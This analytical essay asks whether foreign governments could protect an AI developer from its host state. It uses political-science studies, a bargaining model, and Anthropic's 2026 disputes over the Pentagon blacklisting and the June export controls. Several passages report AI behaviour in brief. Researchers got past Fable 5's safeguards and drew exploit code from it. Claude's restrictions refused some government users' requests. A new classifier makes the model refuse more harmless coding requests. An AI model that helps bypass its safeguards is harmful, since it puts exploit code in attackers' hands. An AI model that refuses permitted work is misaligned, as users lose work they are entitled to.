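The governments of Singapore, Britain and Australia have no authority over the Pentagon or the Commerce Department, so they could protect an American developer only indirectly. A friendly government might provide income that US sanctions wouldn't affect, make the developer's threat to leave the United States credible, or lobby Washington on its behalf. Its laws might give the developer a reason to refuse an American demand, and its officials might make such a demand public. Political scientists have studied versions of most of these mechanisms among copper miners in Chile, factories in Russia and Ukraine, and American firms with allies in Congress. None of this work is about AI developers, though some of the findings should worry them.

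### Income the host state cannot touch

Foreign sales make up for cancelled US contracts only if the US government can't block those sales too. That condition is hard to meet in frontier AI.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why some states can stop business far outside their borders. Money, goods and data travel through networks, and large networks tend to develop hubs that nearly everyone has to use. A state with legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions that let it use that authority, can cut others off from the hub (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). The United States and its allies could do both with the network that banks use to send each other payment messages, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the US government could make companies hand over information but had no institutions for making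 them cut off another country. A state can therefore be home to an industry's most important companies without being able to cut off other countries' access to the industry.

The US government has the authority and institutions to control frontier AI exports, which gave it extensive power when it banned foreign sales of Anthropic's best models in June 2026. Foreign income is safer if the developer can earn it without an American licence, perhaps from an older model that no export control covers. Nobody can recall model weights that a developer has published, but giving a model away brings in little money.

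However much a foreign government buys, its purchases would protect the developer only if the service ran outside US control. That would require the company to move at least part of its operations out of the United States.

### A credible threat to leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman divided people's responses to a disappointing organisation into leaving it (exit) and staying to complain (voice). He applied the idea to governments in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978). By the eighteenth century, a growing part of Europe's wealth was in forms that owners could take abroad, such as money, bills of exchange, company shares and ships. Hirschman recounts that Montesquieu and Adam Smith welcomed this as a restraint on arbitrary rule.

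Only some of a developer's assets can be moved abroad. Model weights fit on a few storage drives and researchers can relocate, but data centres cannot be moved, and export controls can cover the weights.

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned Hirschman's idea into a game between a government and a citizen. The government has taken something from the citizen, who can leave, put up with the loss, or protest, which has some downside for her. If she protests, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her. If leaving would be no better for her than staying, she stays even when ignored, so the government can keep both her and what it took and has no reason to give way. If she would leave when ignored, the government has to choose between keeping her and keeping what it took, and it gives way only if her staying is worth more to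 it. Protest therefore works only if the citizen has an acceptable alternative and the government depends on her. If the alternative is very good, she leaves without protesting.

A foreign government can improve a developer's alternative to staying in the US by offering land, electricity, visas and capital. It has much less influence over how far the US government depends on the company. Clark and his co-authors stress that this dependence is specific to each government and each citizen or group. Washington might need American frontier AI but not Anthropic in particular, as long as OpenAI or Google would take over the work. A threat to leave would be more effective if several developers made it together, but a developer's rivals may prefer to take its contracts.

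In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described a further difficulty that he called the "obsolescing bargain". A government offers a foreign company generous terms to attract an investment. Once the company has sunk its money into a mine or a factory, it cannot easily leave, and the government can raise its taxes or rewrite the contract. A developer that moved its main data centres abroad would be in this position in its new country. An American developer is already in a similar position at home, because every data centre it builds there makes a threat to leave less believable.

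Even a believable threat may not protect a developer. Wellhausen (2012) found that emerging economies vary enormously in how well they keep their contracts with foreign firms, although many economists expect governments to keep them for fear that capital will leave.

### Intercession

*Intercession* means that a foreign government presses the host state on the developer's behalf, or in a way that helps it. *Rival States, Rival Firms* (Strange, Stopford and Henley, 1991), which draws on the experience of more than 50 multinationals in Brazil, Malaysia and Kenya, called modern diplomacy "triangular" because governments now bargain with companies as well as with each other, and companies bargain among themselves. A developer that gets nowhere with Washington can ask the British or Singaporean government to try instead. That government has to care enough about the company to risk goodwill on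 its behalf, and it needs something to offer or withhold that matters to the officials behind the sanction.

A company can try to arrange such help in advance. *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations* (Moran 1973) analyses how the American copper producer Kennecott did so in Chile after Eduardo Frei demanded a Chilean share in its mine in 1964. Kennecott aimed to risk as little of its own capital as possible and to line up supporters in other countries who would share its outrage if Chile took the mine. Chile still nationalised the mine in 1971. GIC's stake in Anthropic could give the company a similar supporter in Singapore.

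Kennecott was a foreign company in Chile, but an American developer in trouble with Washington would be dealing with its own government. *Secure Property as a Bottom-Up Process* (Markus, 2012) studies how Russian and Ukrainian firms in a similar position defended themselves against officials of their own state. In 2004, the Russian telecoms company VimpelCom lost its licences and received enormous tax bills after its owners fell out with the communications minister. Its Norwegian investors intervened through Norway's prime minister. The Russian authorities then cut the tax bills to a tenth of the original amount, restored the licences and dismissed the minister.

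The oil company Yukos had more powerful allies, but they couldn't protect it. After the Russian state moved against its main shareholder, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, in 2003, Senator John McCain called for an investment blockade of Russia. An American court ordered a ten-day delay in the auction of the company's most valuable asset, and an international group of banks then withdrew its financing for the state's purchase. The state still took Khodorkovsky's entire 59 percent stake and imprisoned him. His opponent was the president, while VimpelCom's was a minister whom the president could dismiss. Markus concludes that a business will probably lose a direct confrontation with the central executive, however strong its allies are.

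Markus also surveyed 516 industrial firms in early 2007, 396 of them in Russia and 120 in Ukraine. Managers rated seven kinds of threat from officials, such as extortion by tax agencies and illegal inspections, on a scale from 1 (no threat) to 4 (very high). Firms with a foreign investor or creditor rated these threats 0.28 points lower on average than otherwise similar firms. The difference is statistically significant and fairly large relative to the average rating of 2.38. But it rests on the roughly 3 percent of firms, perhaps 16 or 17, that had a foreign backer. Foreign investors may also have chosen firms that were already safe.

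The survey found the same reduction, 0.28 points, among firms that gave very substantial support to their workers and local communities, although that estimate is less certain. Domestic allies may therefore be as useful as foreign ones. Johns and Wellhausen (2016) argue that when a government breaks a contract with one company, it also hurts that company's suppliers and customers in the same country, which gives them a reason to defend the company. An American developer might get more help from American businesses that rely on its models than from a foreign government.

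These results don't transfer easily to the United States, where a developer can go to independent courts, which Khodorkovsky lacked. But Yukos is a closer comparison than the survey in one respect, because the action against Anthropic came from a cabinet department and the survey mostly measured harassment by lower-level officials.

A commentary published by the Journal of Management Studies suggests that small states with poor access to a major power can use well-connected firms to reach it. A government that values an AI developer partly for its contacts in Washington will find the developer less useful once those contacts break down, which is also when the developer most needs help.

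### A foreign legal duty

A developer may be able to tell American officials that it would like to comply with a demand but that foreign law forbids it. The officials then have to take up the matter with the foreign government or knowingly force the company to break the law there. This could work because, as Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a negotiator who is unable to concede can do better than one who is free to.

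To protect a developer, a foreign law has to forbid what the host state is demanding, and the penalty has to be large and likely enough to give the developer a believable excuse for refusing. A law whose regulator has never fined anybody is a poor excuse. The host state must also accept the excuse, and it often doesn't have to. American courts have held that a foreign prohibition does not by itself excuse a company from obeying an American order, though they may take it into account.

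The developers' memoranda with Britain and Australia are non-binding, so they would not give a developer a reason to refuse its host state. Brussels could provide a better reason than London or Canberra because it has the AI Act. Its relations with Anthropic are worse, but a regulator doesn't need to be on good terms with a company to provide such a reason.

International law can also protect a company through its investors. Investment treaties usually protect foreign firms but not domestic ones. Betz and Pond (2019), in *Foreign Financing and the International Sources of Property Rights*, argue that domestic firms get round this by taking on foreign co-owners or lenders, so that a government which damages the firm also damages a foreigner with treaty rights. Among countries that have investment agreements with the United States, they find that these financial relationships are more common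 where property rights are weak. GIC might have such rights as a shareholder in Anthropic, since the free trade agreement between the United States and Singapore protects each country's investors in the other. But the agreement exempts measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security, and a US administration that had called Anthropic a national-security risk would surely rely on that exemption. Even a successful claim would probably win money for GIC rather than restore Anthropic's contracts.

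### Publicity

Foreign officials can also help a developer by knowing what the host state has demanded and being willing to talk about it. In another of Markus's cases, a business group tried in 2006 to seize control of the Ukrainian vegetable-oil maker Oleyna with the help of local prosecutors. Oleyna had borrowed from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, a lender owned mainly by governments, and it held a joint press conference with the bank's director for Ukraine. More than twenty articles followed in major Ukrainian and foreign newspapers. Employees wrote to the president, and the prosecutors dropped their case.

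The bank's presence made the company's story credible. The publicity also put local officials at risk of punishment by voters or by their superiors in Kyiv. An American official acting against the president's wishes might be similarly vulnerable, but one carrying out the president's policy would have little to fear from superiors. The developer would then have to hope that Congress, the courts or the public objected.

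Secrecy is a more basic obstacle. If the host state makes its demand in a classified document or under a legal order not to disclose it, the developer can't tell foreign officials what the demand is. Officials who work closely with the company may find out anyway. A safety institute that normally receives each new model several weeks before release will notice when one doesn't arrive, though it may not know why. Publicity can also backfire, because a government that might have dropped a demand quietly may not want to be seen giving in to foreigners.

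### A bargaining model

A small model shows how these mechanisms could combine. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real company.

Let *H* be the developer's income at home and *F* its foreign income. The host state's reach, *r*, is the fraction of the foreign income it can stop. The host state demands something that would cost the developer *D* and threatens a sanction if the developer refuses. The sanction would destroy all the home income and the foreign income within reach, a loss of *L* = *H* + *rF*. The host state carries out its threat with probability *p*, so the developer refuses if *D* is greater than the expected loss, *pL*. In every case below, *D* is 40.

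| Case | *H* | *F* | *r* | *p* | *L* | *pL* | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhedged | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 90 | 45 | Complies |
| Hedged | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | Refuses |
| Hedged, full reach | 60 | 40 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | Complies |
| Hedged, full reach, intercession | 60 | 40 | 1 | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | Refuses |
| Hedged, no reach, suspicion | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.7 | 60 | 42 | Complies |

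Foreign income protects a developer only to the extent that it is beyond the host state's reach. With no reach, earning 40 abroad instead of 10 is enough for the developer to refuse. With full reach, the developer loses 100 however it divides its income between home and abroad, so the hedge is worthless. The turning point for the hedged developer is a reach of one half, where its expected loss is exactly 40.

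Intercession can still help a developer whose foreign income is fully exposed, but in this example it has to bring the chance of a sanction below 0.4. Successful publicity, or a threat to leave that the host state took seriously, would also lower *p*. A foreign legal duty raises *D*. If complying under full reach also brought a foreign fine of 15, *D* would rise to 55 and the developer would refuse, because the expected loss from refusing is only 50.

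The last row covers the case where foreign ties anger the host state. American officials may be more willing to punish a developer they suspect of siding with other governments. In this case, their suspicion raises *p* to 0.7, and the developer complies even though none of its foreign income is at risk.

The hedge in this model works because foreign income replaces home income. Suppose instead that the developer keeps its 90 at home and expands from 10 to 100 abroad. With no reach, a sanction still costs it 90, the expected loss is still 45, and it still complies. This case is closer to that of a fast-growing company such as Anthropic, which has been adding foreign customers without giving up American ones. In reality the larger company would be safer, because it would have 100 left after the sanction rather than 10. The model doesn't capture this because it includes only the size of the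 loss, not whether the company could survive it.

The model also leaves out much else. Few sanctions would destroy all of a developer's home income, and a court may suspend one before it does much damage. A sanction would also harm the host state, for instance by depriving it of a useful supplier. Such harm is central to the game that Clark and his co-authors describe, but the model includes it only as part of *p*. The foreign government never makes a demand. The model also doesn't explain how ties affect *p*, although the result depends heavily on whether they lead the foreign government to intercede or make the host state suspicious.

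### Friends in both parties

Studies of companies with ties to rival political groups give some idea of how *p* might respond. In *Hedging on the Hill*, Christensen, Jin and colleagues (2021) examined 8,325 American firms between 1998 and 2016. They scored each firm from 0, for giving campaign money to candidates of only one party, to 1, for supporting equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. After a firm's score rose by one standard deviation, its share price was 1.96 percent less volatile. The effect was larger when government policy was more uncertain.

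Christensen and his colleagues also looked at the days on which Congress debated President Obama's Clean Power Plan. Energy companies' share prices swung more than usual on those days, but less so for companies with ties to both parties. This makes it less likely that giving to both parties is merely a habit of cautious firms, though the researchers accept that they cannot rule this out. The benefit is also modest, a fall of about 2 percent.

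Some of the earlier research they cite suggests that legislators prefer to meet companies that share their views and turn away those with ties to the other party, so a company with ties to both parties may find that neither trusts it. Depending on a single group is also risky. *Political Tie Heterogeneity and the Impact of Adverse Shocks on Firm Value* describes how companies in emerging economies can suffer discrimination when their patrons' rivals take power.

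A foreign government is a weaker hedge than an opposition party. Democrats have some influence in Congress even when Republicans run the government, and they may win the next election, so officials have reason to be careful with a company that Democrats like. A foreign government, such as Singapore's, will never hold power in Washington. It is also much easier to call a company disloyal for courting a foreign government than for donating to both parties, as many large American companies do.

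## Did foreign ties help Anthropic in its 2026 disputes with the US government?

Anthropic had three disputes with the US government in the first half of 2026. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in March over contract terms, the White House opposed wider access to its Mythos model in April, and the Commerce Department barred foreigners from its two newest models in June. No foreign government is on record as taking Anthropic's side in March or April. In June, several foreign leaders asked Washington for access to the models. The ban lasted less than three weeks, but other explanations account for its end better than foreign pressure does.

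### The Pentagon's designation

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept a clause allowing all lawful uses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on the 26th. Over the following week, Hegseth and President Trump designated the company a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and forbade defence contractors to do any business with it, even non-military business. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Claude.

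Anthropic had to sue in two courts, one for each statute the Pentagon had relied on. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and the government appealed, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026). In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

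The final rulings split the same way as the earlier ones. On 27 August Lin struck down the section 3252 designation as unlawful retaliation against a critic of the government. She called the evidence behind the government's actions "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She also noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

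Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) is the fullest statement of the government's case. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and more than once those restrictions had stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way abroad. The Pentagon therefore could not be sure that the model would work when needed. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for favouring more regulation of AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces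 when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). At the start of December, Anthropic had defeated one designation, subject to any appeal, and remained under the other.

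Foreign governments played no visible part in the disputes. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic, from retired military officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, trade associations, employees of OpenAI and Google, Catholic theologians, and others. None came from a foreign government. Britain made Anthropic an offer to attract its business, but the offer did nothing about the Pentagon's decision. No ally publicly complained that removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems would disrupt joint military work.

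The allies' silence is easy to understand, because the dispute was about the terms on which the Pentagon buys software, and few allies would want to tell the American military what to accept from its suppliers. They could have supported Anthropic in court at little risk, but they had little reason to, since the designation didn't stop them from using Claude. The help Anthropic did get came from Americans, as one would expect from Johns and Wellhausen's research on broken contracts.

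### The dispute over Mythos

In April Anthropic gave the first version of Mythos to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix software flaws before attackers had anything similar. The White House objected when Anthropic proposed raising the number to about 120.

More users would find and repair more flaws, but each would also be another place the model could leak from. In April the White House had no licensing rule to enforce its view. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the Commerce Department's action two months later unprecedented, so the administration was relying on Anthropic's wish to stay on reasonable terms.

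Foreign governments had more at stake here than in the Pentagon dispute, since some of the 70 extra places might have gone to their own agencies and banks. But no government is on record as pressing the White House to allow the expansion. One reason may be that few had any access to defend. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that in early June Anthropic was still discussing access with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and that an agreement would have extended access to Mythos beyond the United States and Britain for the first time. Governments without access could also blame Anthropic for their exclusion, since it had chosen the first users.

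Anthropic's best connections that spring were with other parts of the US government. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 30 June 2026) describes ten weeks of close work with the national cyber director, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies on what became Executive Order 14409. Counting back from the post, that work began around 21 April, so Anthropic was helping some officials write AI policy while others were resisting its plans for Mythos and the Pentagon was fighting it in court.

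### The June export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a competitor, then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

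On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these models posed that risk, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

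Officials had several reasons for acting. One told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). Another blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the reported weakness (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials also feared that a user who got past Fable 5's safeguards could use Mythos 5's full hacking ability, since the two share a model.

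In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee. He testified that the decision rested on the government's own risk evaluation, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive that The Wall Street Journal had reported (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said that an "is-informed" letter, the kind Lutnick had sent, doesn't require the State, Defense and Energy departments to agree, and that Commerce had not formally consulted other agencies. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules.

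Anthropic's main defence was that the Amazon method revealed nothing special. It reported in its post that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the ban kept very little from an attacker. But Anthropic finished this testing after the order. The officials had to decide within three days of the release, while the company, by their account, was dismissing the report. They had reason to be cautious, though it is harder to see why caution required a ban on all foreigners worldwide.

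The ban ended in two steps, each with another letter from Lutnick. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the 26 June letter. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the 30 June letter, and Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) lists that letter's conditions.

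| Letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Anthropic's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign person; Anthropic withdrew it worldwide | The same | None |
| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for organisations on a government list and their foreign staff, or for Anthropic's foreign staff | Work with the government on protocols, standards and releases |
| 30 June | No licence needed; public access returned on 1 July | No licence needed, but at first Anthropic restored it only to a set of US organisations | Find and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, report malicious activity |

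In both of the later letters Lutnick kept the right to bring the restrictions back.

### What foreign governments asked for

Britain made the most specific request, which was for its own exemption from the ban. Downing Street lobbied the White House for one the weekend after the order, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of it, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that American officials suggested they were more likely to lift the ban worldwide than for one ally.

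In public, British ministers were much more guarded. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that on 16 June the minister answering questions in the House of Lords said only that the government was "in touch with the US Government" and that American export decisions were not for her to discuss. She did confirm that AISI had tested both models before their release. British officials were therefore better placed than those of almost any other country to judge whether Amazon's discovery mattered, but they didn't publicly vouch for Anthropic. One peer used AISI's work against the company, saying that the institute had found ways round the safeguards before the launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister did not dispute this. Another peer defended the US government, saying that it had used the law available to it to respond to a security flaw and had no hidden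 agenda.

As host of the G7 summit in Evian from 15 to 17 June, President Macron had more opportunity than anyone to raise the matter. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that he discussed options with Amodei and planned to push for European access. When asked whether the G7 countries had requested access to the models, Macron said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep cutting-edge AI to itself, Newsday (2026) reported. He called the order "strictly nationalist" but welcomed the Americans' recognition that such models could be dangerous.

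It isn't clear how forceful the leaders were with Trump in the room. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, attended the leaders' lunch on 17 June and told POLITICO (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026) that nobody had addressed the suspension "head-on". He recalled a more general discussion of how much countries' supply chains depend on one another. Macron may have made his plea elsewhere, or in terms general enough for both accounts to be true.

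The European Commission complained at first and then became more conciliatory. On 14 June its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described Europe as an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*). At a lunch, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of a mutual interest in Europeans having the best models and praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly. By 25 June the Commission had held talks with the White House about access.

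Others said less about the order. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington because the technology should be available to all countries (The National, 2026). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, called for democracies to have unfettered access to top models to protect critical infrastructure (Silicon Canals). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong and that the lesson was to avoid relying on one supplier (Fortune, 2026). Despite Anthropic's ties with Japan, the summit reports by Newsday, POLITICO and Stargardter (*At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*) quote no Japanese official on the ban.

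The British, French and EU approaches count as intercession because all three pressed the US government for something that would also have helped Anthropic. But each asked for access for its own people. There is no record of any of them telling Washington that it was wrong about the risk, or offering anything specific in return for lifting the ban. A British exemption would have helped British banks and hospitals but left Anthropic shut out of every other foreign market. The leaders' main joint idea, a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models, would have let the US government keep deciding who counted as trusted.

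### Why the controls ended

The best evidence against a large foreign influence is that the ban lasted 18 days, about as long as an American official had suggested at the start. The official told Axios on the first day that the government needed time to strengthen its own security and that this could happen within a few weeks. Foreign governments might have shortened the ban a little, but the original plan is enough to explain its length.

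Anthropic also gave the government much of what it wanted. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon method more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is true, the original alarm looks exaggerated. The company also promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for government research, and quick warnings about new jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards).

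In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited "significant progress" in this work. Neither of the later letters mentions allies in the parts that journalists have published. This is only weak evidence that allies had no influence, because an administration that had given way to Macron or Starmer would probably not have said so in writing. The concessions, however, are real and fit officials' complaint from the beginning that Anthropic had not taken them seriously.

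Trump gave a similar account. He told Axios (2026) that he might have considered Anthropic a national security threat a week earlier but no longer did. He had come away from the G7 thinking Amodei was "nice" and "smart", and he praised the company for responding quickly and responsibly. This is the strongest evidence that a foreign government helped Anthropic, since Macron's lunch put Amodei across the table from the president when the company badly needed a hearing. But Macron had invited about a dozen technology executives, including the heads of Anthropic's main American rivals, so Amodei was probably invited because of his company's importance more than a special tie with France. Anthropic's staff had also been meeting Commerce Department officials in Washington since 15 June, two days before the lunch.

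Customers and security experts pressed for the same result. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter against the ban. They argued that the ban made flaws harder to find and fix, and that Kimi, which anyone could download, was nearly as capable. Mythos 5 went back first to a group of US organisations, which suggests that American defenders' needs counted for more than allies' did. Investors also had a lot at stake, with a share offering coming and a valuation that had passed $900 billion, but they seem to have been fairly calm. Many expected Washington to lift the restrictions soon, according to DW.

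The order may have been open to legal challenge. Export lawyers told Reuters it was doubtful whether Anthropic was exporting anything, since people use these models remotely. The ban ended before a judge could rule on this, so the government kept a power whose limits no court had tested. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had tools to restrict their models if they ignored the voluntary process in the June executive order.

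Anthropic had much less to give up in the dispute over the June ban than in the Pentagon dispute. The Commerce Department wanted better safeguards and more cooperation, which Anthropic could supply in two weeks without giving up anything it cared about deeply. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two prohibitions that the company regarded as matters of principle. In terms of the earlier bargaining model, a quick settlement was therefore likely in June with or without foreign support. That foreign governments spoke up only in June, and only the June dispute ended quickly, is thus weak evidence that they helped.

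### OpenAI had better relations and met similar limits

OpenAI was on good terms with the administration. At the G7 lunch its chief executive, Sam Altman, sat beside Trump, who seemed to be joking with him. Yet that same month the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and delay the full public launch, and OpenAI agreed. Altman wrote that the company didn't think this process was quite optimal. OpenAI also called the government's reviews unsustainable, according to Axios.

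The comparison suggests that the models' abilities were a large part of what worried officials, since hostility to Anthropic alone would not explain why they also held back OpenAI. Good relations may instead have affected how the government intervened. OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a legal order three days after its own. But Anthropic had also been asked to pause and, according to the administration, had refused. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its cooperation is weak evidence of how the government would have treated a friendly developer that refused.

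Foreign ties don't seem to have helped OpenAI either. It had agreements with Britain and Singapore, but the US government still decided who could use GPT-5.6 first.

### The June order shows very high reach

Three months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the Commerce Department showed that it could also stop the company's foreign income, at least from its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. With both measures in force, Anthropic couldn't sell these models to the Pentagon or to anyone abroad, and in practice it couldn't sell them to ordinary American customers either.

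The order also cut off the people Anthropic would rely on if it used foreign ties as a hedge. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order barred foreign staff at American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries. The Next Web lists ENISA and NATO among the bodies that lost access to Anthropic's models, although the same article says ENISA's access to Mythos was still under discussion a few days earlier. If the article is right about NATO, the US government disrupted the defences of an alliance it belongs to without giving notice.

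Foreign users may even have made Anthropic more vulnerable at home. City AM reports that officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether and used a ban on foreigners to achieve this, not to punish Britain or Europe. Export law gave them no direct power over Americans using Fable 5 in the United States, but Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners, so the ban shut down the whole service. A developer with reliable nationality checks could have kept its American customers. Avoiding foreign business would not have been enough to avoid the problem, because a developer would still have had foreign nationals among its staff and its users in the United States.

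The order did not cover Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so much of the company's foreign business continued. But the government kept some control even after the legal restrictions ended. By 30 June no licence was required, yet Anthropic was still coordinating with US officials on when Glasswing's international partners could regain access to Mythos 5. These partners, the most likely source of any foreign support against the US government, were therefore among the last to get the model back.

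### The cost to Washington

The opposing argument is that the ban hurt the United States. Its government wants the world to build on American AI, and customers will hesitate if the commerce secretary can switch it off overnight with a letter. Macron warned at the summit that nobody would buy American AI under those conditions. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, the research firm Gartner observed that no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and told its clients to expect more such interventions. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) describes how politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders called for AI that Washington couldn't turn off.

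Lost trust of this kind could protect developers in future. If officials expect each ban to drive away foreign customers, they have a reason to use bans less often, which may be partly why they reopened Fable 5 to the whole world. But the damage builds slowly and is hard to measure. The EU had announced its plan for technological independence before the ban, and Britain had already set up its £500 million fund for domestic AI companies, so neither can be used to measure it. Governments that want to depend less on American AI are also unlikely to reward Anthropic, and more likely to give their money to Mistral.

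Allies also had no full alternative to American AI in the short run. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models might be an attractive backup for some purposes, but that no country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to give the administration second thoughts. In response to the criticism, the White House said that it was balancing innovation with security concerns that also affected allies, and that America led the world in AI by far. Later events suggest that allies' displeasure did not worry the administration much. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, though American testers had it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

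## Can the host state decide which foreign governments test a model?

For about six weeks in autumn 2026, the US government could largely decide which foreign governments tested a model, and it doesn't seem to have needed a legal order. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AISI. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI would keep its early access after all.

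### The model that AISI missed

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI did not test before release, according to ITPro and to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. ITPro was relaying a Financial Times report, and Jones's article appeared the same day, so the two may share a source.

The June export controls did not end AISI's work with Anthropic. The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's technical report on the July model, includes cyber tests by AISI. But Opus 5 was much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws, so US officials had less reason to care who saw it.

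When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to add other partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* asks why this restriction kept AISI from testing the model, since AISI had tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also limited to selected US organisations.

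Timing may be the answer. AISI tested Mythos 5 before the June export controls. September was a bad time for Anthropic to annoy the administration over a British test, because the Commerce Department could still bring those controls back and the company was waiting for a ruling in one of its cases against the Pentagon.

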